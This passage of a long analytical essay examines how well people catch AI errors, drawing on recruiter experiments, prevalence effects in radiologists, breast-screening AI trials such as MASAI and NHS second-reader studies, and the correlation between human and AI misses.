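By these figures, recruiters with the better AI were right one percentage point less often than those with the weaker AI and two points more often than those with no AI. They did significantly worse than the weaker-AI group only on a second measure, which combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it, and that result barely reached the usual threshold for significance. Collins expects that the difference in accuracy would not replicate, but is more optimistic about the differences in time and effort.

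The larger gap is between the recruiters and the AI on its own. Recruiters with the better AI were right 74 percent of the time, but they would have been right 85 percent of the time, and earned a larger bonus, if they had accepted all its recommendations. They must have overruled it on at least one résumé in ten, and mostly wrongly, which doesn't look like inattention. Collins concludes that an employer should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one rather than try to make them more attentive. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), radiologists also gave an AI's predictions too little weight.

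Dell'Acqua's model assumes that a person who makes the effort always reaches the right decision. In the model, a useless AI therefore leads to perfect results, because everyone checks everything, and a moderately good one makes results worse by tempting people to stop checking. Dell'Acqua made this assumption for simplicity and expected the tension between AI quality and effort to remain without it. But the assumption did not hold for the recruiters, who were wrong on more than a quarter of the résumés when working alone. When effort improves accuracy so little, following an AI that is right 85 percent of the time is a good decision, and a recruiter who tries harder may only overrule it more often. The model fits the clerk better, since comparing an entry with the letter nearly always settles whether it is right.

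Collins also points out that Dell'Acqua described the AIs differently, telling one group that the better AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and another that the weaker one had performed "well" and made "some". The recruiters may have responded to these words instead of to the AI's accuracy. To separate the effect of the wording from that of accuracy, an experimenter would have to give some recruiters the better AI with the more modest description.

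The experiment also did not test an AI that is almost always right. According to the paper, the best AI supplied the exact answers, so the recruiters who used it had no errors to catch. *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, an article from the HBS AI Institute, where Dell'Acqua works, instead puts that AI's accuracy at about 99 percent. Recruiters with the other two AIs saw about five and eight wrong recommendations, respectively, in the 32 applications that counted.

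## Radiologists and screeners working at real prevalence

Radiologists who screen for breast cancer are experts whose mistakes can be fatal for patients, and cancers are about as rare in their work as the errors of an AI that is right 99.6 or 99.7 percent of the time. If that rarity makes them miss a larger share of cancers, training and high stakes are not enough to prevent the effect.

### Fifty cancers in the ordinary workload

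Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested this in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* by adding 100 mammograms under false names to the normal workload of a large hospital over nine months. Fifty showed a cancer, and the other 50 came from women who stayed free of cancer for at least two more years. Fourteen radiologists with 5 to 30 years' experience had agreed to take part, but they learned that a case was a test only if they tried to file an abnormal report on it. The added cancers raised prevalence from about 0.3 to about 1 percent, and no radiologist reported recognising a test case.

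Each case went to whichever radiologist was reading at the time, so the researchers treated the whole practice as one reader. Nine months later, six of the 14 radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours. They knew it was a study, and this time half of the cases they read had cancer.

The radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers in the clinic and 12 percent of the same cancers in the laboratory. They wrongly flagged 20 percent of the healthy women in the clinic and 27 percent in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one found each of the other eight, so the missed cancers were visible. The mammograms also carried marks from computer-aided detection, software that points out suspicious spots, but this did not prevent the misses.

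The radiologists' miss rate rose more in the clinic than a stricter criterion alone should have caused. The laboratory figures imply a d′ of about 1.8, and a reader with that d′ who cut false alarms from 27 to 20 percent would miss about 17 percent of the cancers. The clinic figures imply a d′ of about 1.4, which suggests that the radiologists were also worse at telling cancer from healthy tissue there. But each case got only one reading in the clinic, and with so few readings the true d′ could easily be anywhere from about 0.8 to 1.9. The experiment is much better evidence that radiologists missed more cancers in the clinic than it is evidence of the reason.

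Evans and colleagues would have preferred to change only prevalence. But radiologists would notice at once if even a tenth of their patients had cancer, and they cannot spend weeks in a laboratory reading thousands of healthy mammograms. The researchers argue that any explanation other than prevalence must account for why radiologists miss more cancers when they believe they are doing their real job than when they know they are in a study. Lack of motivation is unlikely to be the reason, since people should try harder for real patients.

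A reader who weighed misses against false alarms as the radiologists did in the laboratory, and adjusted ideally to 1 percent prevalence, would have missed more than 90 percent of the cancers. The radiologists missed far fewer, presumably because they cared more about missing a real patient's cancer.

Other explanations remain possible, though. The laboratory session allowed nearly two minutes per case, longer than radiologists ordinarily spend on a scan, and probably involved fewer interruptions. Screening programmes, unlike the laboratory, also monitor how many women their radiologists call back.

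Wolfe reports similar effects in cytologists, who examine cells for signs of cervical cancer, and in newly trained airport screeners, whom he and three colleagues tested in 2013. Because the screeners had not yet spent years looking at harmless bags, long habituation and fading skills can't explain why they missed more of the rare targets.

### Studies that found no effect

David Gur and colleagues had reached a different conclusion in 2003. Fourteen readers looked for lung nodules and two other chest conditions at five levels of prevalence, and the researchers detected no effect on accuracy. They measured accuracy by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). The curve shows a reader's hit rate at each possible false-alarm rate, and the area under it is the probability that the reader gives a randomly chosen diseased case a higher suspicion rating than a randomly chosen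 healthy one.

The AUC covers every possible criterion, so it does not change when a reader becomes stricter. The reader in the table has a d′ of 1.8, taken from the laboratory half of the Evans experiment, which gives an AUC of 0.90 in every row under the usual assumption of two bell curves.

| Healthy women flagged | Cancers missed |
|---|---|
| 27% | 12% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 10% | 31% |
| 5% | 44% |
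| 2% | 60% |

If a study reported only the AUC, all five readers would look equally good, although one misses five times as many cancers as another. The AUC is the right measure of whether rarity reduces a reader's ability to tell cancer from healthy tissue, but patients depend on how many cancers the reader finds at the criterion actually in use.

The two results are therefore compatible if rarity mainly shifts the criterion, but a later analysis of the same data complicates this explanation. *The Prevalence Effect in a Laboratory Environment* (Gur, Bandos and colleagues, 2007) compared the readers' confidence ratings across the five prevalence levels. Ratings for diseased and healthy cases rose by similar amounts as disease became rarer, which is why the AUC stayed the same. Evans and colleagues rightly cite this as consistent with a shift in criterion, but the readers became more willing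 to see disease when it was rare, whereas the radiologists in the clinic apparently became less willing. The experiments with blue dots produced the same reversal when people got no feedback, and a lack of feedback may explain the reversal here too.

Other researchers changed only what radiologists expected. In *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*, Reed, Ryan and colleagues divided 22 experienced radiologists into three groups. All three read the same 30 chest X-rays, half of them abnormal, but each group had a different expectation of how many would be. According to Health Imaging's *Radiology*, the researchers found no evidence that these expectations affected the radiologists' skill. With about seven people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. In *Increasing Prevalence Expectation in Thoracic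 Radiology Leads to Overcall* (2016), 33 radiologists read 47 chest X-rays with patient histories that made cancer seem more or less likely. Raising the expectation led them to report too much.

A radiologist may well respond more to a patient's history than to a statistic about the whole set of scans. If so, telling checkers that an AI is 99.9 percent accurate may affect them less than their own experience of finding no errors. Willis (2012) offers some support for this. When junior doctors interpreted X-rays, both their sensitivity and their specificity (the share of healthy people they correctly cleared) changed with prevalence. Willis thinks the most plausible reason is that doctors adjust their threshold based on the results of previous tests.

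### When no patient depends on the answer

Gur and colleagues used the term "laboratory effect" for the difference between how radiologists read in the clinic and in a study. In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), nine experienced radiologists re-read mammograms they had read in the clinic, mixed with others they hadn't. On average they did significantly better in the clinic, and they differed less from one another there.

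This seems to contradict Evans and colleagues, whose radiologists found fewer cancers in the clinic. But Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013) point out in *Screening Mammography* that the clinic readers in the 2008 study had computer-aided detection and the laboratory readers did not. Clinic records may also overstate the share of cancers that radiologists find there, since doctors often know about a cancer only because a radiologist called the woman back. Evans and colleagues avoided this bias by choosing the cancers first and then recording how the radiologists judged them.

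Soh and colleagues tried to keep the information the same in the clinic and the test. Ten expert readers from the Australian state of New South Wales, with a median of 19 years' experience, re-read up to 200 of their own past cases without knowing the purpose of the study. They tended to find more of the cancers than they had in the clinic, but the difference was not statistically significant, and specificity changed little. Soh and colleagues could not rule out the higher prevalence in the test sets, the artificial setting or the feeling of being watched as causes. They also considered whether limits on recalls had made the readers less willing to call women back in the clinic, since Australian standards suggest recalling as few as 5 percent of women who have been screened before. But in that case the readers should have raised more false alarms in the test, and they didn't.

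The choice of cases offers a simpler explanation. Each test set was meant to contain ten cancers that its reader had caught in the clinic and ten that the reader had missed. This design set clinical sensitivity at 50 percent, far below what such experts normally achieve, so a second attempt would probably go better wherever it took place. Five other experts who read one of these sets in the laboratory found a median of 70 percent of its cancers. The study is therefore weak evidence that test conditions make readers more alert. It is better evidence that the two settings give broadly similar results, because the readers agreed with their own clinical decisions almost as well as the five experts agreed with themselves when they read one set twice under the same conditions.

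### Test sets full of cancers

Researchers enrich test sets with cancers to save time. By the same arithmetic as for rare AI errors, estimating a reader's sensitivity to within 10 percentage points requires about 96 cancers, or about 19,200 mammograms at 5 cancers per 1,000 women. The New South Wales readers examined a median of 6,000 women a year, and a reader at that pace would need more than three years.

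Readers working through a test set enriched with cancers flag far more healthy women than any screening programme could call back. In *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms*, 28 radiologists read the same 200 mammograms, about 30 of which showed cancer. They found 84 percent of the cancers and wrongly flagged 36 percent of the healthy women. About 29 percent of the mammograms they flagged showed cancer. If they read 1,000 ordinary screening mammograms the same way, they would flag 366 women, only four of whom would have cancer.

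Researchers can redo this calculation for any prevalence if they assume that readers keep the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate, but that assumption is in doubt. Radiologists who may call back only 5 or 10 percent of women have to use a much stricter criterion, and researchers can't tell from an enriched set how many cancers they would then miss. Researchers also can't estimate the misses by moving along the ROC curve, as in the table of AUC values. With the d′ these 28 radiologists showed, cutting false alarms to 5 percent would mean missing about 60 percent of the cancers, two to three times what researchers estimate for real screening. The test mammograms must have been harder than ordinary ones, or the readers worked differently.

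AI aids add a further difficulty because a smaller share of their marks are right when the target is rare, as with the simulated AI that judged coloured shapes. For example, if an AI marks 90 percent of cancers and 5 percent of healthy mammograms, most of its marks will be wrong when fewer than 1 in 20 mammograms show cancer.

| | Half of the women have cancer | 5 in 1,000 have cancer |
|---|---|---|
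| Marked mammograms that show cancer | 95% | 8% |
| Unmarked mammograms that show cancer | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,900 |

In the test set, a reader soon learns that marks are nearly always right and that unmarked mammograms are still worth a careful look. In the clinic, with the same AI, a reader learns that most marks are wrong and that unmarked mammograms are rarely worth a careful look. Test-set results may therefore overstate how often readers follow correct marks and how often they catch cancers the AI missed.

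*Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, published in 2026, had radiologists read 129 cancers and 129 benign lumps. The researchers told them that the two would be about equally common, to avoid distorting their thresholds. This helped the radiologists choose a threshold that suited the test, but not one that suits a clinic where cancer is much rarer. The researchers caution that some of their measures, such as the share of positive results that are correct, depend on prevalence and will not generalise. The AI's apparent benefit also depended on the measure, as the AUC improved modestly but diagnostic accuracy didn't change significantly.

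### Miss rates in ordinary screening

Evans and colleagues cite estimates that screening misses 20 to 30 percent of breast cancers. The miss rate in their clinic was 30 percent, which Wolfe takes as a sign that "perhaps, half" of the errors in screening might be due to low prevalence. The match between the two rates is not enough to support that estimate. The researchers chose cancers with a range of difficulty, which Wolfe describes as fairly subtle, and the radiologist who picked the cases could see every one. In ordinary screening, dense tissue or poor positioning hides some cancers completely, and readers would miss those at any prevalence.

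The estimates also depend on who counts the misses. Researchers usually look back at the earlier mammogram of a woman who was later found to have cancer and ask whether a radiologist should have seen the cancer then. According to Evans and colleagues, estimates range from 10 to 35 percent, partly because some reviewers have seen the later mammogram and know the cancer is there. Routine audits can also leave out misses. In New South Wales, a cancer that both readers passed does not count as a miss, even if the next screening round reveals it.

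Even a perfect count of misses would combine errors with different causes. Eye-tracking researchers traditionally divide radiologists' misses into three roughly equal groups: cancers the eyes never landed on, cancers they rested on for less than about half a second, and cancers the radiologist examined at length and then dismissed. A stricter criterion for reporting a cancer would mainly add to the last group, and ending the search too soon would mainly add to the first. This division doesn't show how many misses in each group are due to rarity. Measuring that would require the same radiologists to read similar cases at a different prevalence. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95 percent for baggage screeners, but without a similar comparison, that figure doesn't show how many of the missed items the officers would have found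 if such items were common.

Diagnostic mammograms, which are given to women who already have a lump or another symptom, provide a rough comparison with screening. Kaunitz, a commentator on research into these examinations, notes that cancer is ten times as common among these women as among women at screening. If rarity caused half of the misses in screening, radiologists should miss noticeably fewer cancers in this group. *Do radiologists vary widely how they interpret diagnostic mammograms* (2008) reports a median sensitivity of 79 percent among 123 radiologists who read 35,895 such mammograms. The median radiologist therefore missed about 21 percent of the cancers, which is within the range for screening. However, the two groups of women have different cancers, and the radiologist reading a diagnostic mammogram knows where the lump is. Individual radiologists' sensitivity also ranged from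 27 to 100 percent, and this variation could hide an effect of prevalence.

Norwegian records come closer to showing a shift in radiologists' criterion during real work. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists’ performance*, analysed 2.9 million screening readings by their position in the radiologist's batch, adjusting for the time of day, the weekday and the radiologist. Both correct and false alarms became less frequent later in a batch. This would happen if radiologists became more reluctant to raise an alarm after a run of healthy women, though fatigue might also cause it.

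## Trials of AI with human readers in breast cancer screening

Several countries have put AI into their ordinary breast screening, where cancers occur at their usual low rate and researchers can follow the women for years afterwards. No other field measures the combined performance of people and AI so well. In European programmes, two people usually read every mammogram. If they disagree or have doubts, further readers decide whether to recall the woman for tests, a step known as arbitration or a consensus meeting. Radiologists are in short supply, so most of the trials test whether AI can take over some of the reading without missing more cancers. The usual measure of missed cancers is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next scheduled screening.

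### The MASAI trial

MASAI, run in southwest Sweden, was the first randomised trial of AI in breast screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women to either AI-supported reading or standard reading by two radiologists (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*).

In the AI group, a commercial system called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score in their worklist. For scores of 8 and above, the system also marked suspicious areas, but the marks stayed hidden until the radiologist had read the images and chosen to show the marks. The system flagged about the top 1 percent of examinations as extra high risk, and the researchers told radiologists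 to recall the women with flagged examinations unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. Before each session, the radiologists rolled a die to decide which group's examinations to read.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the results on interval cancers after two years of follow-up. The numbers of interval cancers below are calculated from the rates in that paper.

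| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44 percent less reading in the AI group and found 29 percent more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms.

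The main question was whether screening with AI was non-inferior on interval cancers, meaning not worse than the old method by more than a margin fixed in advance. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, explain that they set the margin at 20 percent more interval cancers, after weighing the additional cancers against the reading saved. The AI group had 0.88 times as many interval cancers as the control group, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper limit was just below 1.20, so the AI met the non-inferiority criterion.

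The trial therefore makes it unlikely that AI-supported reading leads to more than about 17 extra interval cancers for every 93 that would occur without it. It does not show that AI reduced them. Allegretto, in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, reports a 12 percent reduction, but this is a difference of 11 cancers, which could easily be due to chance.

The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant, but its size is hard to interpret. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the control group. Some of the extra 65 may be due to chance. The rest presumably had counterparts in the control group that were still undiagnosed two years later. If the control group had 65 undiagnosed cancers that would eventually have caused harm, its true sensitivity was only about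 62 percent. If none of the extra 65 would ever have caused harm, the AI group's useful sensitivity was about 77 percent, three points above the control group's. The types of cancer suggest that many of the extra cancers mattered. Most were small invasive tumours, and the AI group had no more low-grade in situ cancers than the control group. These are the kind least likely to progress.

### A different prevalence for each reader

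The score also changes how rare cancer is among the scans that each radiologist reads. Lång and colleagues published the breakdown for the first 80,000 women in the trial. The reading times below use their assumption that a radiologist reads 50 examinations an hour.

| AI score | Women | Cancers found | Women per cancer found | Reading time per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | 5,077 | 102 hours |
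| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 | 4 hours |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 | 33 minutes |

Lång and colleagues wanted this to influence the radiologists. They expected people who knew how common cancer was in a group to raise fewer false alarms among low-risk women and miss fewer cancers among high-risk ones. The ideal checker from signal detection theory would also adjust to how common cancer was, and would need evidence about 400 times as strong to recall a woman with a score of 1 to 7 as to recall one with a score of 10. The radiologists did shift in that direction, recalling 1.2 percent of women with scores of 1 to 9 and 14 percent of those with a score of 10.

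Reading the scans scored 1 to 7 is very close to checking an AI that is right 99.98 percent of the time. The radiologists spent about 600 hours on it and found six cancers. Their catch rate also depends on how many cancers they missed, which a Norwegian study lets us estimate roughly. The study, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, reports that the version of Transpara used in MASAI gave 55 percent of interval cancers a score below 10. If that share held in Sweden, about 45 of the AI group's 82 interval cancers came from examinations scored 1 to 9, which one radiologist had read. Radiologists found about 50 cancers in those examinations, so they would have caught roughly half of the cancers there, compared with nearly nine in ten in examinations scored 10.

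This looks like the low-prevalence effect, but cancers that the AI scores low are probably also harder for anyone to see. Lång and colleagues cite studies in which only 20 to 30 percent of interval cancers showed highly suspicious signs on the earlier mammogram, so even a fully alert reader would have missed most of them.

Lång and colleagues concluded from the unchanged rate of false alarms that the AI had not introduced a harmful automation bias. But that rate doesn't capture the misses that result when a radiologist trusts a low score too much. The later count of interval cancers is more reassuring, though it reflects the whole procedure and can't show whether the scores made radiologists less careful. The trial also changed the number of readers and introduced the scores and marks at the same time, so it can't show which change led to the extra cancers being detected. According to Allegretto,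 Lång plans to run the AI on the control group's mammograms to see whether the scores changed misses and false alarms, and a review of the interval cancers is under way.

The radiologists often overruled the AI's strongest warnings. In the safety analysis, they recalled 189 (39 percent) of the women flagged as extra high risk and cleared the other 301. Of those recalled, 136 had cancer. Hernström and colleagues take these results as evidence that people are needed to keep false alarms down. To judge this fully, one would need to know how many of the cleared women later had an interval cancer.

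The radiologists may have learned to work with the system during the trial. With AI support they found 20 percent more cancers than the control group after 80,000 women and 29 percent more by the end. This implies that, among the women screened last, they found about 7.2 cancers per 1,000 with AI support and 4.6 in the control group. Hernström and colleagues suggest that feedback from recalled women increased the radiologists' trust in the system, though chance could explain some of the increase in detection. Radiologists also get this kind of feedback on their hits and false alarms long before they learn about their misses.

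Studies in other countries have found similar gains. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that in Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings with AI, while false positives fell from 2.39 to 1.63 percent. It also cites a German study of 463,094 women, in which detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. In Korea, where one radiologist reads each scan, *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports 5.70 cancers per 1,000 with AI support and 5.01 without. None of these studies randomised women, so differences between the women or the readers may account for part of the gain.

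### AI as the second reader in the NHS

In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested a different arrangement, in which the AI replaces one of the two readers. They ran Google's mammography AI on old scans from 115,973 women at five NHS screening services and counted every cancer that doctors diagnosed within 39 months, including those found at the next screening round three years later. By this demanding standard, the AI alone had a sensitivity of 54 percent, compared with 44 percent for the first human reader. The AI flagged a quarter of the interval cancers, but it recalled 6.5 percent of all women, compared with 5.5 percent for the first reader.

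Replacing the second reader with the AI looked like a clear improvement at first. Kelly and colleagues calculated that, before arbitration, a person paired with the AI would find 231 cancers that two people had missed but would miss 40 that the two people had found.

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, then had human readers do the arbitration. From the records of 45,602 women at two of the services, they identified 8,732 cases that would have gone to arbitration, either with two human readers or with one reader and the AI. Twenty-two NHS readers, working in pairs, decided each case after looking at the current and earlier mammograms, the first reader's notes and, where the AI had taken part, its boxes around suspicious areas. Only one of the readers had used AI before, and no patient's care depended on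 their decisions.

The table converts the published percentages into approximate numbers of women. Of the 723 women with cancer, 352 had theirs found at the original screening, 136 had interval cancers and 235 had cancers found at the next round.

| | Cancers flagged, of 723 | Healthy women flagged, of 44,879 |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 437 | 3,140 |
| First reader or AI, before arbitration | 473 | 5,300 |
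| First reader and AI, after arbitration | 356 | 1,440 |
| Two human readers, before arbitration | 403 | 3,900 |
| Two human readers, after arbitration | 347 | 1,570 |

After arbitration, the AI arrangement was non-inferior to two human readers, with a margin of 5 percentage points. It cut initial readings by 46 percent but needed 53 percent more arbitrations. It found 70 more cancers than the two human readers before arbitration, but only nine more afterwards.

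### What the people added and took away

The arbitrators overruled 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 false recalls, or 74 percent, but they also overruled its recalls of 93 women who had cancer. Of these women, 13 had cancers that the original screening had found, 28 had interval cancers, and 52 had cancers found at the next screening round.

The AI flagged about 332 of the cancers that the original readers had found, and the arbitrators overruled it on only 4 percent of them. It also flagged about 105 cancers that were found only later, after those readers had missed them. The arbitrators overruled it on 76 percent of these, about the same share as for the healthy women it had flagged. The shares are approximate because, at one centre, women flagged by both the first reader and the AI skipped arbitration.

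The arbitrators weren't necessarily careless. An AI that flags 7 percent of healthy women would also flag about 26 of the 371 later cancers by chance. Warren and colleagues checked 84 of the 93 overruled cases and found that in 36 of them the AI had boxed the wrong place, so the arbitrators had no good reason to believe it, and tests at the clinic might have cleared the woman anyway. In 44 cases it had boxed the cancer correctly, though in 20 of these it had also drawn other boxes. Three-quarters of the women whose flags were overruled had earlier mammograms, which the AI does not analyse, and the readers may have seen no change since the last one. That is a sensible reason to dismiss most flags, but it can lead readers to dismiss a slow-growing cancer.

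The first reader's contribution was to catch cancers the AI missed. The AI had flagged nothing in about 20 of the 352 cancers found at the original screening, and the first reader had flagged about 17 of these. This 85 percent catch rate overstates the reader's ability, because the group includes only cancers that human readers found at the time. The first readers had also worked without seeing the AI's answer, so it could not have misled them, as wrong prompts seem to have misled the readers in the eye-tracking experiment by Taib and colleagues.

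The human readers recalled about 1,700 fewer healthy women than the AI alone, but they also flagged 81 fewer women with cancer. The original screening had missed the cancer in 74 of those 81 women.

This comparison isn't quite fair, because a service that relied on the AI alone would set it to flag fewer women. Nobody ran that arm, but I can roughly estimate its result using the usual bell curves. With a threshold strict enough to raise only as many false alarms as the human readers did after arbitration, the AI would flag about 330 cancers if all 723 are treated as one group, or about 375 if the cancers found at the original screening are treated separately from the later ones. The human readers and the AI together flagged 356. I can't tell from this whether the human readers did anything that a stricter threshold would not have done.

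*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in Aberdeen that ran an AI alongside normal reading by two people for 10,889 women. The readers saw the AI's result only when it flagged for recall a woman they had already passed, which happened 1,345 times. They recalled 55 of these women, and 11 had cancer, in addition to the 106 found by normal reading.

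Only one flag in 122 led to a cancer, so the readers were again looking for something rare. They spent half a minute or less on 63 percent of the flags. Using the midpoint of each time band, the whole review took about 12 hours, or roughly an hour for each cancer found, and longer if every panel member's time is counted. That is far more cancers per hour than reading low-risk scans found in MASAI. The number of cancers among the 1,290 women they did not recall will not be known until the three-year follow-up is complete. More than half of these flags fell on something that looked unchanged since the previous mammogram, the same kind of evidence that may have misled Warren's arbitrators.

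### Scans that nobody reads

Given the MASAI figures, an obvious next step would be to let the AI clear scans scored 1 to 7 by itself. Among the first 80,000 women, this would have cut the AI group's readings from 46,345 to about 15,900, 81 percent below the control group's. It would have missed at most six of 244 cancers, and perhaps fewer, since radiologists recalled some women for symptoms the women had reported.

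Researchers in Córdoba, Spain, tested letting AI clear low-risk scans without a human reader in a trial called AITIC. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs (AITIC)* describes the plan, in which people would read only scans that the AI system Transpara scored above 7. The researchers read the scans of 31,301 women both this way and by standard double reading. According to the abstract published by France's Institut national du cancer, the AI strategy cut radiologists' workload by 63.6 percent and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000. It also raised recalls by 14.8 percent, too much to meet the trial's non-inferiority test.

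Leaving scans unread cannot increase the number of cancers detected, so the gain must have come from the scans that two people still read with the AI's support. That gain outweighed any cancers missed in the unread scans. The extra recalls also came from the scans people read, so the trial makes a weak case for AI support but a fairly good one for leaving low-risk scans unread. Detection rose by 1.6 per 1,000 with ordinary digital mammograms but stayed about the same with tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image.

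The phrase "AI alone" can mislead in other trials. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study of 55,581 women, AI alone found 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists (confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04). But *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that examinations above the AI's threshold went to a consensus conference. The AI did the initial search for cancers, while people still removed false alarms by deciding whom to recall.

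An AI that clears scans unsupervised also needs someone to monitor whether it still works. Kelly and colleagues ran Google's system silently at 12 London sites in 2023 and 2024, with settings based on scans from 2016. It flagged 11 to 12 percent of women for recall, about two to three times as many as the first readers did, and the researchers reset its threshold after about two weeks. They noticed the excess because recalls are common, but a rise in missed cancers would be much harder to detect. Screening found 73 cancers among the 9,266 women in that test, so if the AI had started to miss an extra tenth of them, the difference would have been about seven women over more than two months.

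## Measurements of whether people and AI make the same mistakes

Radiologists in the MASAI trial seem to have caught a much smaller share of the cancers that the AI scored low than of those it scored highest, perhaps partly because cancers that are hard for an AI to detect are also hard for people to detect. If people and an AI tend to miss the same things, a checker's overall skill is a poor guide to how many of the AI's errors they will catch.

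### When both miss

Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2002), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, treated a mammogram reader and a computer aid as one system, whose reliability depends on whether the two fail on the same films. The arithmetic is short. Suppose one checker misses a share a of the targets and another misses a share b. If they fail independently, both miss a share ab. Now give each checker a score of 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. The covariance of the scores is the amount by which the true share of joint misses exceeds ab. The error correlation, ρ, is that covariance divided by the two standard deviations, √(a(1−a)) and √(b(1−b)). Rearranging gives

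P(both miss) = ab + ρ√(a(1−a)b(1−b))

If two checkers miss 20 and 10 percent of targets, both miss the same target 2 percent of the time when their misses are independent, and 5.6 percent of the time when the correlation between their misses (ρ) is 0.3.

Suppose the one with the 10 percent miss rate is an AI that looks for cancer, and the other is a radiologist who re-reads the scans the AI marks as clear. If they fail independently, the radiologist catches 80 percent of the cancers the AI missed. If ρ is 0.3, the radiologist catches only 44 percent of them, even though the radiologist's detection rate across all cancers is still 80 percent.

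The more accurate the AI is, the smaller the correlation (ρ) between its errors and the human's that can make human checking useless. The table shows the ρ at which the same radiologist's catch rate falls from 80 percent to 40 percent, and to zero.

| AI's miss rate | ρ at which the catch rate is 40% | ρ at which the catch rate is zero |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.1% | 0.03 | 0.06 |

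If the correlation between people's mistakes and those of a very accurate AI were 0.03, the radiologist would catch half as many of the AI's errors as if the mistakes were independent. A researcher might still consider the mistakes practically independent because the correlation is so small. Researchers have mostly measured this correlation on tasks where the AI is wrong at least 8 percent of the time, so their coefficients don't apply directly to an AI that is wrong 0.1 percent of the time.

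An employer might hire three checkers and go by the majority. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, recalls the reasoning behind such panels, the Condorcet jury theorem, which states that if voters are independent and each is right more often than not, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. But when errors are rare, a checker can be right about 99.9 percent of entries and still miss most of the errors. If three independent checkers each miss a share m of the errors, the majority misses 3m² − 2m³, which is more than m when m is between one half and 1.

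With the insurer's old model, where a clerk misses 30 percent of errors, a majority vote of three such clerks would miss 22 percent. With the better model, where a clerk misses 60 percent, the majority would miss 65 percent. It would also raise almost no false alarms, much like one clerk with a stricter criterion for objecting. If the insurer instead acted whenever any of the three objected, misses would fall to 22 percent, but false alarms would rise from about 10 per 10,000 entries with one clerk to 30.

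### Why two checkers miss the same thing

Some cases are hard for both people and AI. For example, dense tissue can hide a cancer from both, and reorganising the work won't reveal it.

The person and the AI may also lack the same information. If a radiologist and an AI both see only an X-ray, neither knows that the patient has a cough. An employer can change this by giving the person information the AI didn't have, such as the patient's history or, for the insurer's clerk, the customer's earlier claims.

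When errors are rare, both checkers can become more reluctant to flag them. Suppose that two checkers each miss 10 percent of errors in departments where errors are common and 60 percent where they are rare, and that their misses are independent within each kind of department. If half of all errors come from each kind, the correlation between the checkers' misses across all errors is about 0.27, even though they share no blind spot. A manager can weaken this correlation by making one checker flag errors more readily, which is easiest with an AI because its threshold is a setting.

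Finally, the person may see the AI's answer before making a judgement. A manager can remove this cause completely by having the person answer first, and several experiments have tested workflows that keep the two judgements independent.

Hiding the AI's answer from people does not make their errors independent of the AI's, though. In the NHS arbitration study, the first readers never saw the AI's answer, yet they and the AI missed many of the same cancers, about 35 percent of the total. If those readers found 44 percent of cancers, as first readers did across a larger group of services, the correlation between their errors and the AI's (ρ) was about 0.5. Part of that correlation probably comes from cancers that nobody could have seen at the time.

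### Radiologists who counted the same evidence twice

Agarwal and colleagues studied how experts use an AI's opinion about evidence they have already examined. They had 227 radiologists judge chest X-rays from 324 past patients, with and without an AI's estimated probabilities, and with and without the patient's clinical history. Five experienced chest radiologists also judged every case, and the study treated their average opinion as the correct answer.

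The AI had only the X-ray, but it was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists, and an ideal reader who combined both estimates would have been more accurate still. When radiologists could see the AI's estimates, they moved their own 18 percent closer to them but on average got no closer to the correct answer. Seeing the estimates made radiologists more accurate when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and less accurate when it was unsure. The clinical history, which the AI lacked, improved radiologists' accuracy by only 4 percent.

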